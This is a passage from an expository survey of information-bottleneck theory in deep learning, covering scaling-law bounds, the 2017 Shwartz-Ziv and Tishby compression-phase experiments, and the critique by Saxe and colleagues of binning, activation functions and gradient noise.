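The first term has a simple origin. When an ideal learner's model is correct, its excess loss on each label equals the information which that label provides about the unknown function. The sum over all labels cannot exceed the information there is to learn. For the Dirichlet source, the full bound in nats is

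dκ · ln(1 + m/κ) · [ln(36e·nκ) + (2/d)·ln(2m)] / (2n) + 3κ/m.

With d = 10, κ = 100, 10,000 hidden units and 10 million examples, the bound is 0.036 nats. Multiplying both the width and the number of examples by ten lowers it to 0.0040. Apart from the logarithms, the two terms fall as 1/n and 1/m.

The data exponent is therefore about 1, as for a source with finitely many parameters. Despite its infinite width, this source is less rich than the smooth distribution, because the information in the m-unit approximation grows only logarithmically with m. The theorem derives its power law from a specific prior over networks, and that law is much steeper than the measured curves of language models.

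The bound is also loose for narrow networks. A learner that always assigns each label a probability of one half has an excess loss of at most 0.0625 nats on this source, so the bound is informative only when m exceeds 48κ. Jeon and Van Roy conjecture that the bound is tight up to logarithmic factors but do not prove this. They also assume that the learner performs perfect Bayesian inference within its limited model. Their 2022 analysis includes a separate term for the error that arises when a real network fails to do so, but they set this term to zero because they had no tools to study it.

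Their main practical result is that, for a given amount of computing power, the number of parameters that minimises the bound grows in proportion to the number of examples, again apart from logarithms. They take computing power to be the number of parameters times the number of examples. The result agrees with the advice of Hoffmann and colleagues. In Jeon and Van Roy's experiments, which used up to about 150,000 synthetic examples and ordinary gradient descent, the relation approached this proportionality as computing power grew.

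That agreement is only weak evidence about the values of the exponents. If the loss falls as one power of model size and another power of data, the best model size is proportional to the amount of data whenever the two powers are equal, whether both are 1 or both are 0.3.

### Dividing by n or taking a square root

The way information enters a bound can change the exponent by a factor of two. If a learner extracts information proportional to n^ν, a bound proportional to that information divided by n falls as n^(−(1−ν)). Bounds based on Hoeffding's inequality take the square root of that ratio, so they fall as n^(−(1−ν)/2).

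*Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better with Scale* (Finzi, Kapoor and colleagues, 2025) bounds the generalisation gap of large language models. The bound's main quantity is C, the length of the model's description in nats divided by the number of training tokens. One term is proportional to C, and others are proportional to √C. One of the square-root terms becomes small when the loss varies little from token to token. The bound allows for tokens that depend on each other.

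In their example, a model has one parameter for every 20 training tokens and stores each parameter in 3 bits. C is then about 1/9, and the gap is at most about 1.8 nats per token, compared with a training loss of about 2. If tokens per parameter and bits per parameter stay fixed, C does not fall with scale. Finzi and colleagues argue that the information in a model grows more slowly than its size, so larger models need fewer bits per parameter. They take the power law of the total loss from experiments and explain only why the gap need not overtake the other parts of that loss.

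### A bottleneck on what a regression learns

The bottleneck trade-off can also apply to everything a learner extracts from its training set. *Information bottleneck theory of high-dimensional regression* (Ngampruetikorn and Schwab, 2022) studies this for linear regression with many coefficients. Here X is the training set, Y is the true coefficients, and T is the fitted model. Some of the bits in the fitted model describe the true coefficients, and the rest describe noise in the training data.

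The trade-off is simpler to see with one coefficient. Suppose the coefficient's prior has variance 1, and a learner sees 15 measurements of it, each with noise of variance 1. Their average contains ½ log₂ 16 = 2 bits of information about the coefficient, but storing that average exactly would take infinitely many bits. The learner can use fewer bits by adding random error to the value it stores.

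| Variance of the added error | Bits about the training data | Bits about the coefficient | Bits about the noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/15 | 2.04 | 1.54 | 0.50 |
| 1/60 | 3.01 | 1.85 | 1.16 |
| None | Unlimited | 2.00 | Unlimited |

Going from the first row to the second costs 0.97 bits, of which only 0.31 are relevant. Further precision is worth even less.

With many coefficients, the result depends on the spectrum of the data, which is how much the inputs vary in each direction. Suppose the variance of the i-th direction is proportional to i^(−s), with s greater than 1, and the true coefficients are equally large on average in every direction. After n examples, the signal-to-noise ratio in direction i is proportional to n·i^(−s), so the learner can estimate the coefficients well in about n^(1/s) directions and poorly in the rest. If one treats the directions as separate problems, the relevant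 information grows as n^(1/s) and the excess loss falls as n^(−(1−1/s)). The loss exponent, 1−1/s, is 1/2 for s = 2 and 0.09 for s = 1.1.

Compression does not change that exponent. For Gaussian variables, the best bottleneck solution drops every direction whose signal-to-noise ratio is below 1/(β − 1), where β is the weight on relevant information in the bottleneck objective. At β = 2, it drops directions with more noise than signal and loses half a bit of relevant information in each direction it keeps, which doubles the remaining variance of those coefficients. The number of directions it keeps is still proportional to n^(1/s). A fixed β therefore multiplies the error by at most a constant, and the spectrum still determines the exponent. This inference relies on the simplified example, which ignores chance correlations between directions. Those correlations matter when the number of coefficients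 is comparable to n.

### Assumed spectra in a theory of language models

Majumdar presents the terms of a language model's scaling law within a framework that starts from the same Markov chain as bottleneck theory. The loss is the floor H(Y|X) plus the larger of two terms, one falling as a power of the amount of training data and the other as a power of the number of parameters. Neither the floor nor the ceiling on reliability produces a power law.

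The power laws come from the spectrum of a "dependency kernel". This is a table of how much information each token of an output gives about each other token, once the input and the rest of the output are known. Majumdar averages the table over many tasks and breaks it down into patterns, or modes. The data exponent then follows from these steps:

1. Assume that the weight of the k-th mode is proportional to k^(−s).
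2. Assume that the part of the prediction target in that mode, measured by its square, is proportional to k^(−r), with r greater than 1.
3. Assume that the training data has the same modes with similar weights, and that the network learns each mode as kernel ridge regression would, with an error proportional to k^(−r)/(1 + c·n·k^(−s)) for some constant c.
4. The network has then learned the modes up to about k = n^(1/s) and not the later ones.
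5. Adding up the error over all modes gives a loss proportional to n^(−(r−1)/s), provided that r is less than s + 1.

The last two steps are a derivation, but the first two assume power laws. Setting r = s gives the exponent 1 − 1/s of the regression example, where the signal was spread over directions in proportion to their variance. If r is larger than s + 1, the exponent stays at 1. I(X;T) does not appear in the calculation, so the result does not depend on whether a layer has compressed its input.

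Deriving the exponent for model size requires two more assumptions. The first is that a network with N parameters has a budget proportional to N^(1/q), where q depends on the architecture. The second is that representing a mode uses an amount of this budget inversely proportional to the mode's weight. The resulting exponent is (r − 1)/(q(s + 1)). Dividing it by the data exponent gives s/(q(s + 1)), which can be checked against measurements.

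Majumdar compares this ratio with corrected estimates from the data of Hoffmann and colleagues, 0.348 for model size and 0.366 for training data. Their ratio is 0.95, which Majumdar considers consistent with q close to 1 and a moderately large s. But if q = 1, s must be about 19, which would give the hundredth mode 10^19 times less weight than the tenth. Even a ratio of 0.90 would require s = 9. The paper's rough estimate for a transformer of fixed depth is q = 2, which limits the ratio to at most 0.5. These numbers would support the theory only if someone independently measured such a steep spectrum.

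The dependency kernel for an output of a given length is a finite table with no more modes than tokens, so its spectrum cannot follow a power law indefinitely. The paper also derives the usual sum of two power laws as a special case for balanced model size and data. But when two terms are equal, their sum is twice their maximum, so the formulas can share exponents there but not constants.

### A bottleneck of width

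In *Exact Scaling Laws for a Random-Features Bigram Model*, Enoch and Dohmatob (2026) study a language model that predicts the next word from the current one. It represents each of V words by a fixed random vector of m numbers and learns only a linear map from these vectors to predictions. Here, unlike in the information bottleneck, "bottleneck" refers to a small m, which leaves too few adjustable numbers to give every word its own prediction.

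Suppose the i-th most common word has a frequency proportional to i^(−z). With enough data, the loss due to limited width depends on z as follows:

- If z is greater than 1, the loss falls as m^(−(z−1)). This has the same form as the law for model size that Michaud and colleagues derived from skills of unequal frequency.
- If z = 1, the loss falls approximately as log(V/m)/log V, which is not a power law.
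- If z is less than 1 and V is very large, widening the model hardly helps until m is a substantial fraction of V.

For text, Enoch and Dohmatob measured z = 0.935 on WikiText-2 and 0.944 on OpenWebText, both below 1. Their predictions closely matched the measured losses on both datasets, but those losses do not follow the simple power law. For example, solving their equation for z = 1 and the 50,257 words of OpenWebText shows that a model with 50 numbers per word misses 79% of the achievable reduction in loss, one with 500 misses 57%, and one with 5,000 misses 32%. The second tenfold increase shrinks the missed share by a larger proportion than the first, whereas a power law would shrink it by the same proportion each time.

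The loss in these formulas is also a training loss, and Enoch and Dohmatob compare it with the training loss of the best unrestricted model on the same data. The narrow model fits its training data worse, and the theory does not cover whether it generalises better. A small width also does not reduce mutual information. Even if each word's random vector is a single continuous number, different words almost certainly get different vectors, so T still determines the word exactly and I(X;T) equals H(X) at every width.

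## The 2017 experiment that reported a compression phase

Unlike these derivations, Tishby's explanation of generalisation requires a network to discard information about its input. The first evidence for it came from networks small enough to measure completely. Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby (2017), in *Opening the Black Box of Deep Neural Networks via Information*, tracked each layer across the information plane from its random starting weights to the end of training, where Tishby and Zaslavsky had only sketched a hypothetical path in 2015.

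### Task, network and measurement

Each input was a pattern of 12 binary numbers representing points spread evenly over a sphere. There are 4,096 such patterns, all equally likely, so H(X) is 12 bits. The patterns fall into 64 groups whose members are rotations of one another. Rotating the sphere never changed the label, so a pattern's group, which takes at most 6 bits to specify, is enough to predict its label.

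To label each pattern, the researchers calculated a number that stays the same when the pattern is rotated. They subtracted a threshold, chosen to make the two labels equally common, and used a steep S-shaped function to convert the result into the probability of label 1. I(X;Y) was about 0.99 bits out of a possible 1, so the best possible classifier would be wrong at most about once in 200 patterns.

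The networks had up to seven fully connected layers, with 12, 10, 7, 5, 4, 3 and 2 units. The hidden units used tanh, a function that maps any number to a value between −1 and 1. The researchers trained the networks using stochastic gradient descent on the cross-entropy loss, with no explicit regularisation. They repeated each experiment 50 times, each time with new starting weights and a new random choice of training patterns.

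They measured information as follows:

1. Stop training at some point and run all 4,096 patterns through the network.
2. Divide the range from −1 to 1 into 30 equal bins, and replace each unit's output by its bin.
3. Treat each combination of bins across a layer as one value of T.
4. Count how often each value of T occurs with each pattern, and calculate I(X;T) and I(T;Y) from these frequencies and the known probabilities of the labels.

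A layer of two units has 900 possible combinations of bins, and a layer of 12 units has about 5 × 10^17. The network has no randomness once its weights are fixed, so a given pattern always produces the same combination. I(X;T) is 12 bits if every pattern has its own combination, and 4 bits if the patterns share 16 combinations equally. Compression in this experiment means that more patterns come to share a combination, and researchers dispute whether the network itself then loses information.

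### A short rise and a long fall

At the start of training, the deeper layers held little information about the label. In networks trained on 85% of the patterns, I(T;Y) rose in every layer during the first few hundred epochs (passes through the training data). I(X;T) then fell for thousands of epochs, while I(T;Y) continued to rise. The published snapshots run to epoch 9,000, so this compression took up more than 95% of the training shown. The 50 networks followed similar paths and ended at nearby points on the plane.

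The fitting phase was unsurprising, because reducing the cross-entropy loss amounts to raising I(T;Y). Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby had less reason to expect compression, since the loss did not reward simple representations.

They regarded I(T;Y) as a measure of generalisation because they calculated it over all 4,096 patterns, not only those used for training. With 85% of the patterns in the training set, however, only 614 were new to the network, so the rise in I(T;Y) mostly reflects performance on patterns it had trained on.

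### Drift and diffusion

The gradient describes how the loss would change with each weight. Stochastic gradient descent estimates it at each step from a mini-batch, a small random group of training examples, so the estimate varies from one batch to the next. For each layer, the researchers compared the average gradient with its standard deviation across batches and called the ratio of the two the signal-to-noise ratio.

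The ratio was high at first and dropped near epoch 350, at about the time compression began. Before the drop, in what they called the drift phase, successive updates mostly pushed the weights in a consistent direction. Afterwards, in the diffusion phase, the updates mostly cancelled out and the weights moved almost at random. Ten thousand equal steps in one direction move a weight 10,000 step lengths, but the same number of random steps typically moves it only about 100.

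Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby proposed that diffusion causes compression:

1. Once the training error is small, the average gradient is close to zero and the differences between mini-batches dominate.
2. The weights then wander at random, but only among values that keep the training error low.
3. Over time, the probability distribution of the weights approaches the one with the highest entropy that this constraint allows.
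4. Weights drawn from that distribution also maximise H(X|T), the uncertainty about the input that remains when the layer is known.
5. H(X) is fixed and I(X;T) = H(X) − H(X|T), so I(X;T) falls. The low training error keeps I(T;Y) high.

The result would be the smallest I(X;T) for a given I(T;Y), which solves the bottleneck problem. If this is right, progress late in training depends mostly on random noise. The researchers therefore suggested that much simpler algorithms could replace stochastic gradient descent in the diffusion phase.

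Saxe, Bansal and colleagues (2019) point out in *On the information bottleneck theory of deep learning* that the weak point is step 4. The entropy of the weights describes how much they vary between training runs, while H(X|T) describes uncertainty about the input in a single trained network. If a thousand runs produce a thousand different networks, each of which gives every input its own value of T, the weights have high entropy across runs, but H(X|T) is zero in every network.

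Goldfeld and Polyanskiy also say the link from diffusion to compression is heuristic. *A Critical Review of Information Bottleneck Theory and its Applications* (2021) objects that the account does not rigorously explain how noise can be added without harming generalisation.

### A later version of the argument

*Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks*, Shwartz-Ziv's thesis, includes a more explicit derivation from 2019, written with Painsky and Tishby:

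1. Split the weights into their values at the end of the drift phase and the random displacement they have accumulated since.
2. Each unit in the next layer then receives the sum of two parts, a signal from the earlier weights and a random part from the displacement.
3. In very wide layers, and under assumptions about independence, the two parts behave like independent Gaussian variables.
4. In directions that do not affect the loss, the random part keeps growing. If it counts as noise, the information about the signal in such a direction is at most ½ log₂(1 + signal power / noise power), which falls towards zero.

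The derivation treats this as a limit on all the information one layer holds about the layer below. But at any moment the displacement is fixed and the same for every input, so the random part is also a function of the layer below and carries information about it. The table shows the effect for a single direction with a signal power of 1 and measurement noise of 0.01.

| Power of the random part | Information about the signal | Information about the whole layer below |
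|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.67 bits | 3.40 bits |
| 1 | 0.50 bits | 3.83 bits |
| 10 | 0.07 bits | 5.05 bits |

The total rises as the random part grows. The random part acts as pure noise only for someone who does not know the displacement, so this argument also wrongly equates variation across many training runs with uncertainty inside one network.

Drift and diffusion may still matter for generalisation in other ways. *A Theory of Generalization in Deep Learning* (2026) uses the distinction to explain how mini-batch training suppresses label noise that a network has fitted. The average push stays constant in directions that reflect real structure in the data, so it adds up in proportion to the number of steps. It shrinks as n^(−1/2) in directions that reflect only label noise, which leaves mainly diffusion.

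### The mini-batch test

If the change in the gradients causes compression, changing when one happens should change when the other does. *Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks* tests this by varying the mini-batch size. For each size, Shwartz-Ziv and his co-authors recorded the iteration at which I(X;T) began to fall and the iteration at which the signal-to-noise ratio changed fastest. The two increased together, roughly linearly. The same trend appeared on the MNIST digits with a tanh network whose five hidden layers had between 20 and 500 units.

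This makes a coincidence in timing unlikely but does not establish which event causes the other. Batch size also affects how soon the training error becomes small, and both events could follow from that even if gradient noise had no effect on I(X;T). Removing the noise is a more direct test. Saxe and colleagues did this by computing every gradient from the full training set, and they still found compression in tanh networks.

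The thesis also examines ResNet-32, a much larger image-recognition network, on the CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 photographs. The gradients again went through two phases. I(X;T) was too hard to measure at this scale, so the researchers instead calculated the Gaussian limit from their derivation. This limit fell during the diffusion phase, but it applies only to the signal part, so its fall does not show that I(X;T) fell.

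### Closeness to the bottleneck curve

Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby also reported that the trained layers lay on or very close to the theoretical curve, which gives the highest I(T;Y) possible for each I(X;T).

On this task, a layer's closeness to the curve in height would be weak evidence by itself. A representation that encodes only the more likely label holds roughly 1 bit about X and at least 0.95 bits about Y. The curve therefore rises almost to its maximum of 0.99 within the first bit and stays nearly flat up to 12 bits. The raw input and any layer that predicts the label well all lie close to it.

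In a second, more demanding check, the researchers took each layer's label predictions and used the first bottleneck equation to calculate the best assignment of inputs to values of T for many values of β. They then chose the β whose assignment was closest to the layer's own, as measured by the average Kullback–Leibler divergence. For the five layers shown in the thesis, the chosen β agreed with the slope of the curve at the layer's position, and it decreased with depth, as the 2015 proposal had predicted. This check used binned activations, so it too depends on the bins.

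### Faster training with more layers

Adding hidden layers greatly reduced the number of training steps needed for good generalisation. The layers nearest the output compressed first and fastest, and a layer compressed more quickly when the one before it had already compressed. The researchers concluded that the main benefit of depth is computational.

*Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks* reports that the time to reach 98% accuracy fell with the number of layers k roughly as k^(−1/α), with α = 0.55. By this fit, a network with five layers would reach that accuracy about 19 times as fast as a network with one. The diffusion theory predicts that α is at most 0.5, which implies a speedup of at least 25 times, so the fitted value is close to the predicted range but outside it. The fit measures time in training steps, and each step takes more computation in a deeper network.

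### Training on 3% to 85% of the patterns

In one set of experiments, Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby varied n, the number of training examples. They trained networks with six hidden layers on 3% to 85% of the patterns, or about 120 to 3,500 examples, and plotted each layer's final position on the information plane.

More data raised I(T;Y) and brought the layers closer to the theoretical curve. For each layer, the end points for different training sizes lay along a smooth line. I(X;T) hardly changed in the first layers, which keep most of the information about the input even with random weights. In the middle layers it increased with n, which the researchers attributed to a larger training set making more details of the input useful for predicting the label.

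The input compression bound needs such growth in I(X;T) to be compatible with shallow learning curves, but the researchers gave no formula for it.

They also did not fit an exponent to a learning curve. Their plots show I(T;Y) against I(X;T), not error against n, and label each line with its training size. The task is poorly suited to measuring an exponent anyway, because its training sizes differ by a factor of only 28 and the largest training set contains nearly all the possible patterns. Even if a learner memorised its examples and guessed the rest, its error over all patterns would fall from 48.5% to 7.5% across this range, and it would fall linearly with n rather than as a power law.

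With 5% of the patterns, or about 205 examples, the fitting phase looked much as it did with 85%, and I(X;T) again fell afterwards. This time, though, the layers also lost much of their information about the label. Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby attributed this to overfitting and thought the compression phase was largely responsible, because it discarded relevant information as it simplified the representation. They noted that stopping training early would avoid the problem.

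Label predictions therefore improved as I(X;T) fell with 3,500 training examples, but worsened as it fell with 205. The input compression bound tightens in both cases. If the networks trained on 205 examples continued to fit their training data, their generalisation gap grew while the bound on it shrank.

### The researchers' own caveats

Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby acknowledged that if there is no noise and each input has a fixed label, the mutual information I(X;Y) is the same for a simple rule as for one that assigns labels by coin flips, provided that the labels are equally common. They argued that a small amount of noise solves this problem, because it makes a complicated rule's labels harder to predict from the input.

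They also recognised that their measurements relied on knowing the exact probabilities of all inputs and labels. Large real-world problems would require estimating the information from samples, which they left outside the scope of the paper. They were nonetheless convinced that their observations were general, and expected the transition between the phases to be sharper in larger networks. They left open why layers end up where they do for a given training size. Their broadest conclusion was that compression could explain the success of deep learning if the findings held for other networks and tasks.

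### Reception in 2017

The work attracted wide attention after a video of a talk by Tishby in Berlin circulated among AI researchers. According to Quanta Magazine's *New Theory Cracks Open the Black Box of Deep Learning* (2017), Geoffrey Hinton wrote to Tishby that it was rare to hear a talk with "a really original idea" that might solve a major puzzle. Alex Alemi of Google Research thought the bottleneck could be useful for understanding and designing networks. A blog post with the same title as the paper, *Opening the black box of deep neural networks via information* (2017), described the excitement as fully justified. Geiger's *On Information Plane Analyses of Neural Network Classifiers* (2020) credits the paper with popularising the information plane as a tool and lists later studies with mixed results.

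Tishby's claims became bolder during the year. Tishby (2017) announced a November lecture at the Technion, an Israeli university, on "a novel comprehensive theory" of large-scale learning. He told Quanta Magazine that in unpublished experiments on MNIST, networks with 330,000 connections, compared with 282 in one of the original networks, had shown the same two phases with an even sharper transition. He said, "I'm completely convinced now that this is a general phenomenon."

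Brenden Lake, who studies how people and machines learn, called the findings an important step but saw no sign of the two phases in how children learn handwritten characters, which they can do from a single example. Andrew Saxe, then at Harvard, said that some very large networks have no long compression phase, because their developers stop training early, yet still generalise well. Tishby replied that the networks Saxe's group had analysed differed from standard architectures, and that the bottleneck limit still described their generalisation better than other methods did.

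## The challenge from activation functions, exact linear models and full-batch training

Saxe and six co-authors set out their objections in full in a paper that they submitted in 2017 to ICLR, a major machine-learning conference. The conference published it in 2018, and an updated version followed in a physics journal in 2019. Saxe and colleagues divided the theory into three claims:

1. Training consists of a fitting phase and then a compression phase.
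2. Compression is the reason that deep networks generalise well.
3. The random, diffusion-like movement of the weights in stochastic gradient descent causes compression.

They concluded that none of these claims is true in general. A bottleneck explanation of learning curves depends on the first two.

### From tanh to ReLU

*Opening the black box of deep neural networks via information* reports much the same phases for a second labelling rule that lacks the rotational symmetry of the first. Saxe and colleagues kept the original task and changed the activation function, the function each unit applies to the weighted sum of its inputs.

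They first repeated the original experiment with Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby's code, using tanh units, 30 bins and batches of 256 patterns, and the two phases appeared again. They then replaced tanh in the hidden layers with the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which outputs zero for any negative sum and leaves positive sums unchanged. ReLU is much more common than tanh in practical networks.

ReLU activations have no upper limit, so bins between −1 and 1 would not cover them. Saxe and colleagues finished training the network, found the smallest and largest activations of any unit at any epoch, and divided that range into 100 equal bins. With these bins, I(X;T) rose throughout training in every ReLU layer. Only the output layer compressed, and its two units used a sigmoid, an S-shaped function that levels off at 0 and 1. The tanh and ReLU networks both performed well on test patterns.

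### One unit and 30 bins

To find out why the activation function matters, Saxe and colleagues studied a network with one input, one hidden unit and one output. The input X has a Gaussian distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, and the hidden unit, with weight w, computes h = tanh(wX). They divided the range from −1 to 1 into 30 equal bins, and T is the bin that contains h.

I(X;T) can be calculated exactly in three steps:

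1. For each bin, invert tanh to find the range of inputs that land in it.
2. Use the Gaussian distribution to find the probability p_i of that range.
3. Calculate the entropy −Σ p_i log₂ p_i. This equals I(X;T), because X determines the bin.

The table gives the results for five weights, along with those for a ReLU unit, h = max(0, wX), with bins of the same width.

| Weight w | I(X;T) with tanh | I(X;T) with ReLU |
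|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1.0 bits | 0.0 bits |
| 0.1 | 2.6 bits | 1.1 bits |
| 1 | 4.9 bits | 3.3 bits |
| 10 | 2.0 bits | 5.1 bits |
| 100 | 1.2 bits | 6.8 bits |

With a very small weight, all the tanh activations lie close to zero. Half fall into the bin just below zero and half into the bin just above it, so T shows only the sign of X. At w = 1, the activations cover all 30 bins almost evenly, and the information is close to its maximum of log₂ 30, or 4.9 bits. With larger weights the unit saturates, meaning most activations are very close to −1 or 1. At w = 100, the two outermost bins contain 98.7% of the activations, and T again shows little more than the sign of X.

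The ReLU unit outputs zero for half of its inputs, but its outputs for the other half spread over more bins as w grows. Once w is large, each doubling of w adds about half a bit of mutual information. A unit whose weight increases during training would therefore show fitting followed by compression with tanh, but only a steady rise with ReLU.

### Saturation in the full network

The same thing happens in the full network if its weights start small and grow. Saxe and colleagues argue that tanh networks can hardly avoid this. Near zero, tanh is almost a straight line, so a network with small weights can compute only a linear function of its input. To learn a nonlinear rule, it needs larger weights that move some units onto the curved parts of tanh. The weights grew in every network where they measured them.

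Histograms of the activations confirmed that the last three layers of the tanh network saturated at both limits by the end of training. This alone limits I(X;T) to a low value. A layer of three units with 30 bins each has 27,000 possible combinations, enough to give each of the 4,096 patterns its own, so I(X;T) could reach 12 bits. If all three units saturate, only eight combinations remain and I(X;T) is at most 3 bits. In the ReLU network, the share of activations at zero stayed roughly constant while the nonzero activations spread out.

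Saturation could also explain why training slows down during the compression phase, which Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby attributed to diffusion. Where tanh is flat, a small change to a weight hardly affects the unit's output, so the gradients passing back through that unit are small.

The tanh result is still correct, because the activations did gather near −1 and 1 and the fixed bins captured that change. But the shape of the activation function caused the gathering, and this mechanism does not preferentially discard details that are irrelevant to the label.

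### Larger networks and two other estimators

The result might still have depended on the small network or the crude bins. Saxe and colleagues therefore tried a kernel density estimator, which treats each activation as if it contained Gaussian noise with variance σ². They set σ² to 0.1. Two inputs then count as different only if their activations lie far enough apart to stand out from the noise. For P inputs with activations h₁ to h_P, the estimator gives an upper limit:

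I(X;T) ≤ −(1/P) Σᵢ log₂ [(1/P) Σⱼ exp(−‖hᵢ − hⱼ‖² / (2σ²))].

This limit is 12 bits if the activations of all 4,096 patterns are far apart, and it falls as they gather into clusters. A similar formula gives a lower limit.

Averaged over 50 training runs on the original task, the tanh layers compressed again, though less than with binning, and the ReLU layers did not. The results for two other activation functions fitted the same explanation. Softsign, x/(1 + |x|), which approaches the same two limits as tanh but more slowly, produced modest compression. Softplus, ln(1 + eˣ), a smooth version of ReLU, produced none.

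Saxe and colleagues also trained networks on the MNIST digits, with hidden layers of 1,024, 20, 20 and 20 units. They kept the later layers narrow because the estimator is more accurate with few units. The tanh network compressed, while the ReLU network did so only in its sigmoid output layer. These results come from a single training run for each network, because the calculation took a lot of computation.

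The third method estimated each layer's entropy from the distance between each activation and its second-nearest neighbour. The estimate falls as activations move closer together. It fell in several tanh layers but in none of the ReLU layers.

The three methods agree, but they are less independent than they seem because each measures activations on a fixed scale. Doubling every activation in a ReLU layer loses no information, and the next layer can cancel the change by halving its weights. But the doubled activations occupy more bins, lie further apart relative to the noise, and have a nearest-neighbour entropy one bit higher per unit. The weights of the ReLU networks grew during training, which tends to raise all three measures.

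The choice of 100 bins for the whole run has a similar effect. Suppose the largest activation in the run is 20, so each bin is 0.2 wide. A unit whose activations lie between 0 and 1 early in training uses only five bins, but it uses all 100 once its activations reach 20. The ReLU experiments thus show that layers separate more inputs at a fixed resolution, but not whether the layers would compress if the bin width scaled with the activations.

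### Different bins, different histories

Saxe and colleagues demonstrated this dependence on the measurement by moving the bins for tanh. They spaced the bins evenly over the weighted sum that enters each unit, from −50 to 50, rather than over the activation. This places many narrow bins near −1 and 1, where the activations of a saturated unit lie. In the one-unit example, with 30 such bins, the information rises from 1.0 bit at w = 1 to 3.6 bits at w = 10, whereas with bins spaced evenly over the activation it drops from 4.9 to 2.0 bits. When they measured the full tanh network with the new bins, compression disappeared from most layers, although the network and its training were the same.

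They also tried the finest bins the computer's precision allows, roughly 2^32 values per unit. In most layers I(X;T) stayed at 12 bits throughout training because every input pattern had its own combination of activations. It fell only in the smallest layers near the output, close to the end of training, when units had moved so far into the flat parts of tanh that the computer rounded different activations to the same number.

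The choice of scale also affects comparisons between networks. For example, one linear network might multiply its input by 10 and then by 0.1, while another multiplies by 1 both times. Both return the input unchanged, so they generalise equally well on any task. If the input has variance 1 and noise of variance 1 is added to the hidden unit, the hidden unit holds 3.3 bits about the input in the first network and 0.5 bits in the second. A bound that depends on these numbers would give the two networks different guarantees for identical predictions.

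Binning also makes the order of the layers on the information plane uncertain. Suppose two inputs produce activations of 0.01 and 0.02 in one layer, which fall into the same bin, and the next layer multiplies them by 50 before applying tanh. The new activations are 0.46 and 0.76, which fall into different bins. The second layer then seems to hold information that the first has lost, which would violate the data processing inequality. The inequality holds for the actual activations, but it need not hold for the binned values, because the next layer is not computed from them.

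For a deterministic network with continuous inputs, the mutual information is generally infinite, so no choice of bins can approximate it. Saxe and colleagues say that a binned measure may still be useful if it predicts generalisation, but that this needs evidence. Binning in effect adds noise to the activations. The networks have no such noise during training or testing, so they see no clear reason why robustness to it should matter.

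### A linear student that generalises without compressing

Testing the second claim, that compression causes good generalisation, requires a case where both quantities are known. Saxe and colleagues used networks in which every unit outputs the weighted sum of its inputs. A fixed "teacher" network with random weights labelled the data, and a "student" network with one hidden layer of 100 units learned from those examples. The teacher received 100 Gaussian inputs and produced one number, to which the researchers added noise. Half of the variance in the labels was this noise, which no student could predict.

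In this setting the test error follows directly from the difference between the weights of the teacher and the student. The information is also exact once one assumes noise of a given size in the hidden layer, and Saxe and colleagues chose a variance of 1. If s_i is the size of the signal relative to this noise in the i-th independent direction, then

I(X;T) = Σ ½ log₂(1 + s_i²).

The paper's formula lacks the factor ½, which doubles the values but does not change whether they rise or fall. A direction contributes 0.007 bits when s_i is 0.1 and 1.7 bits when it is 3, so information increases as a student with small initial weights learns.

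The student's I(X;T) rose and never fell, and the student generalised well, with little overfitting. A deeper linear network with five hidden layers of 50 units did not compress either. A second student overfitted badly and lost information about the labels, but its I(X;T) followed a similar path to the first student's. The two students therefore moved similarly along the horizontal axis of the information plane but had very different test errors.

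Saxe and colleagues attribute the second student's overfitting to its having as many training examples as inputs, 100 of each, but they give the same numbers for the first student. The difference they do report is that the first student learned from the full training set at each step and the second from batches of five. The cause of the contrast between the two students is therefore unclear, though this does not affect the finding that one network generalised without compressing.

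They also tested the opposite combination, compression with poor generalisation, by training tanh networks on 30% of the patterns in the original task, or about 1,230 examples. Averaged over eight runs, these networks overfitted modestly while continuing to compress. Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby had seen something similar with 5% of the patterns.

Together, the experiments contain an example of every combination:

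| | Generalised well | Overfitted |
|---|---|---|
| Compressed | tanh network in the original experiment | tanh network trained on 30% of the patterns |
| Did not compress | ReLU network; first linear student | second linear student |

On these measures, compression is neither necessary nor sufficient for good generalisation. The results don't rule out the weaker claim that compression makes good generalisation more likely among otherwise similar networks. Four or five networks are too few to test that claim, which requires a larger set like the 540 that Kawaguchi and colleagues later compared.

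The overfitting tanh networks do not contradict the input compression bound either. If the last hidden layer held 3 bits, the bound for 1,230 examples at 95% confidence would still allow a generalisation gap of 6.7 percentage points. Saxe and colleagues also did not measure a learning curve, so their results bear on whether compression explains a small gap at a given n, but not on how fast the gap shrinks as n grows.

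The linear experiments are also a special case. All the inputs had the same variance, and the teacher's weights were random, so no direction in the input was expected to be more important than another. In real data, the inputs that vary most may also be the most relevant. Saxe and colleagues mention this possibility but do not investigate it.

### Training without gradient noise

Tanh networks still compressed under full-batch gradient descent, which has no gradient noise because every update uses the whole training set. Their paths on the information plane were much the same as with stochastic gradient descent. ReLU networks did not compress under either method, and the choice of method made little difference to a linear network. Compression in tanh networks therefore did not require gradient noise, and the noise did not produce compression in the ReLU or linear networks.

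Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby had also pointed to a drop in the gradients' signal-to-noise ratio at about the time compression began. Saxe and colleagues found this drop in every setting they examined, including ReLU networks whose hidden layers did not compress on either the original task or MNIST.

They reproduced it in a linear network with one input, one hidden unit and one output, trained on 100 examples. The hidden unit's weight grew throughout, so its information about the input could not fall. The ratio dropped anyway because the average weight change across examples approaches zero near the minimum of the training loss, while the differences between examples remain. Suppose that early in training, four examples give changes of 1.1, 0.9, 1.2 and 0.8 to a weight. The average is 1 and the standard deviation is 0.16, a ratio of about 6. Near the minimum, the same examples might give changes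 of 0.1, −0.1, 0.2 and −0.2. The standard deviation is still 0.16, but the average is now zero, so the ratio is zero too.

The drop thus marks when the network gets close to the minimum. It occurs even in full-batch training if one calculates the ratio across individual examples, although differences among their gradients then add no randomness to the weight updates. In a tanh network, the units may just happen to saturate at about the same time as the network approaches the minimum.

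Saxe and colleagues concluded that gradient noise did not contribute substantially to compression in the cases they studied. These experiments don't rule out that it does in other networks.

### Thirty relevant inputs and seventy irrelevant ones

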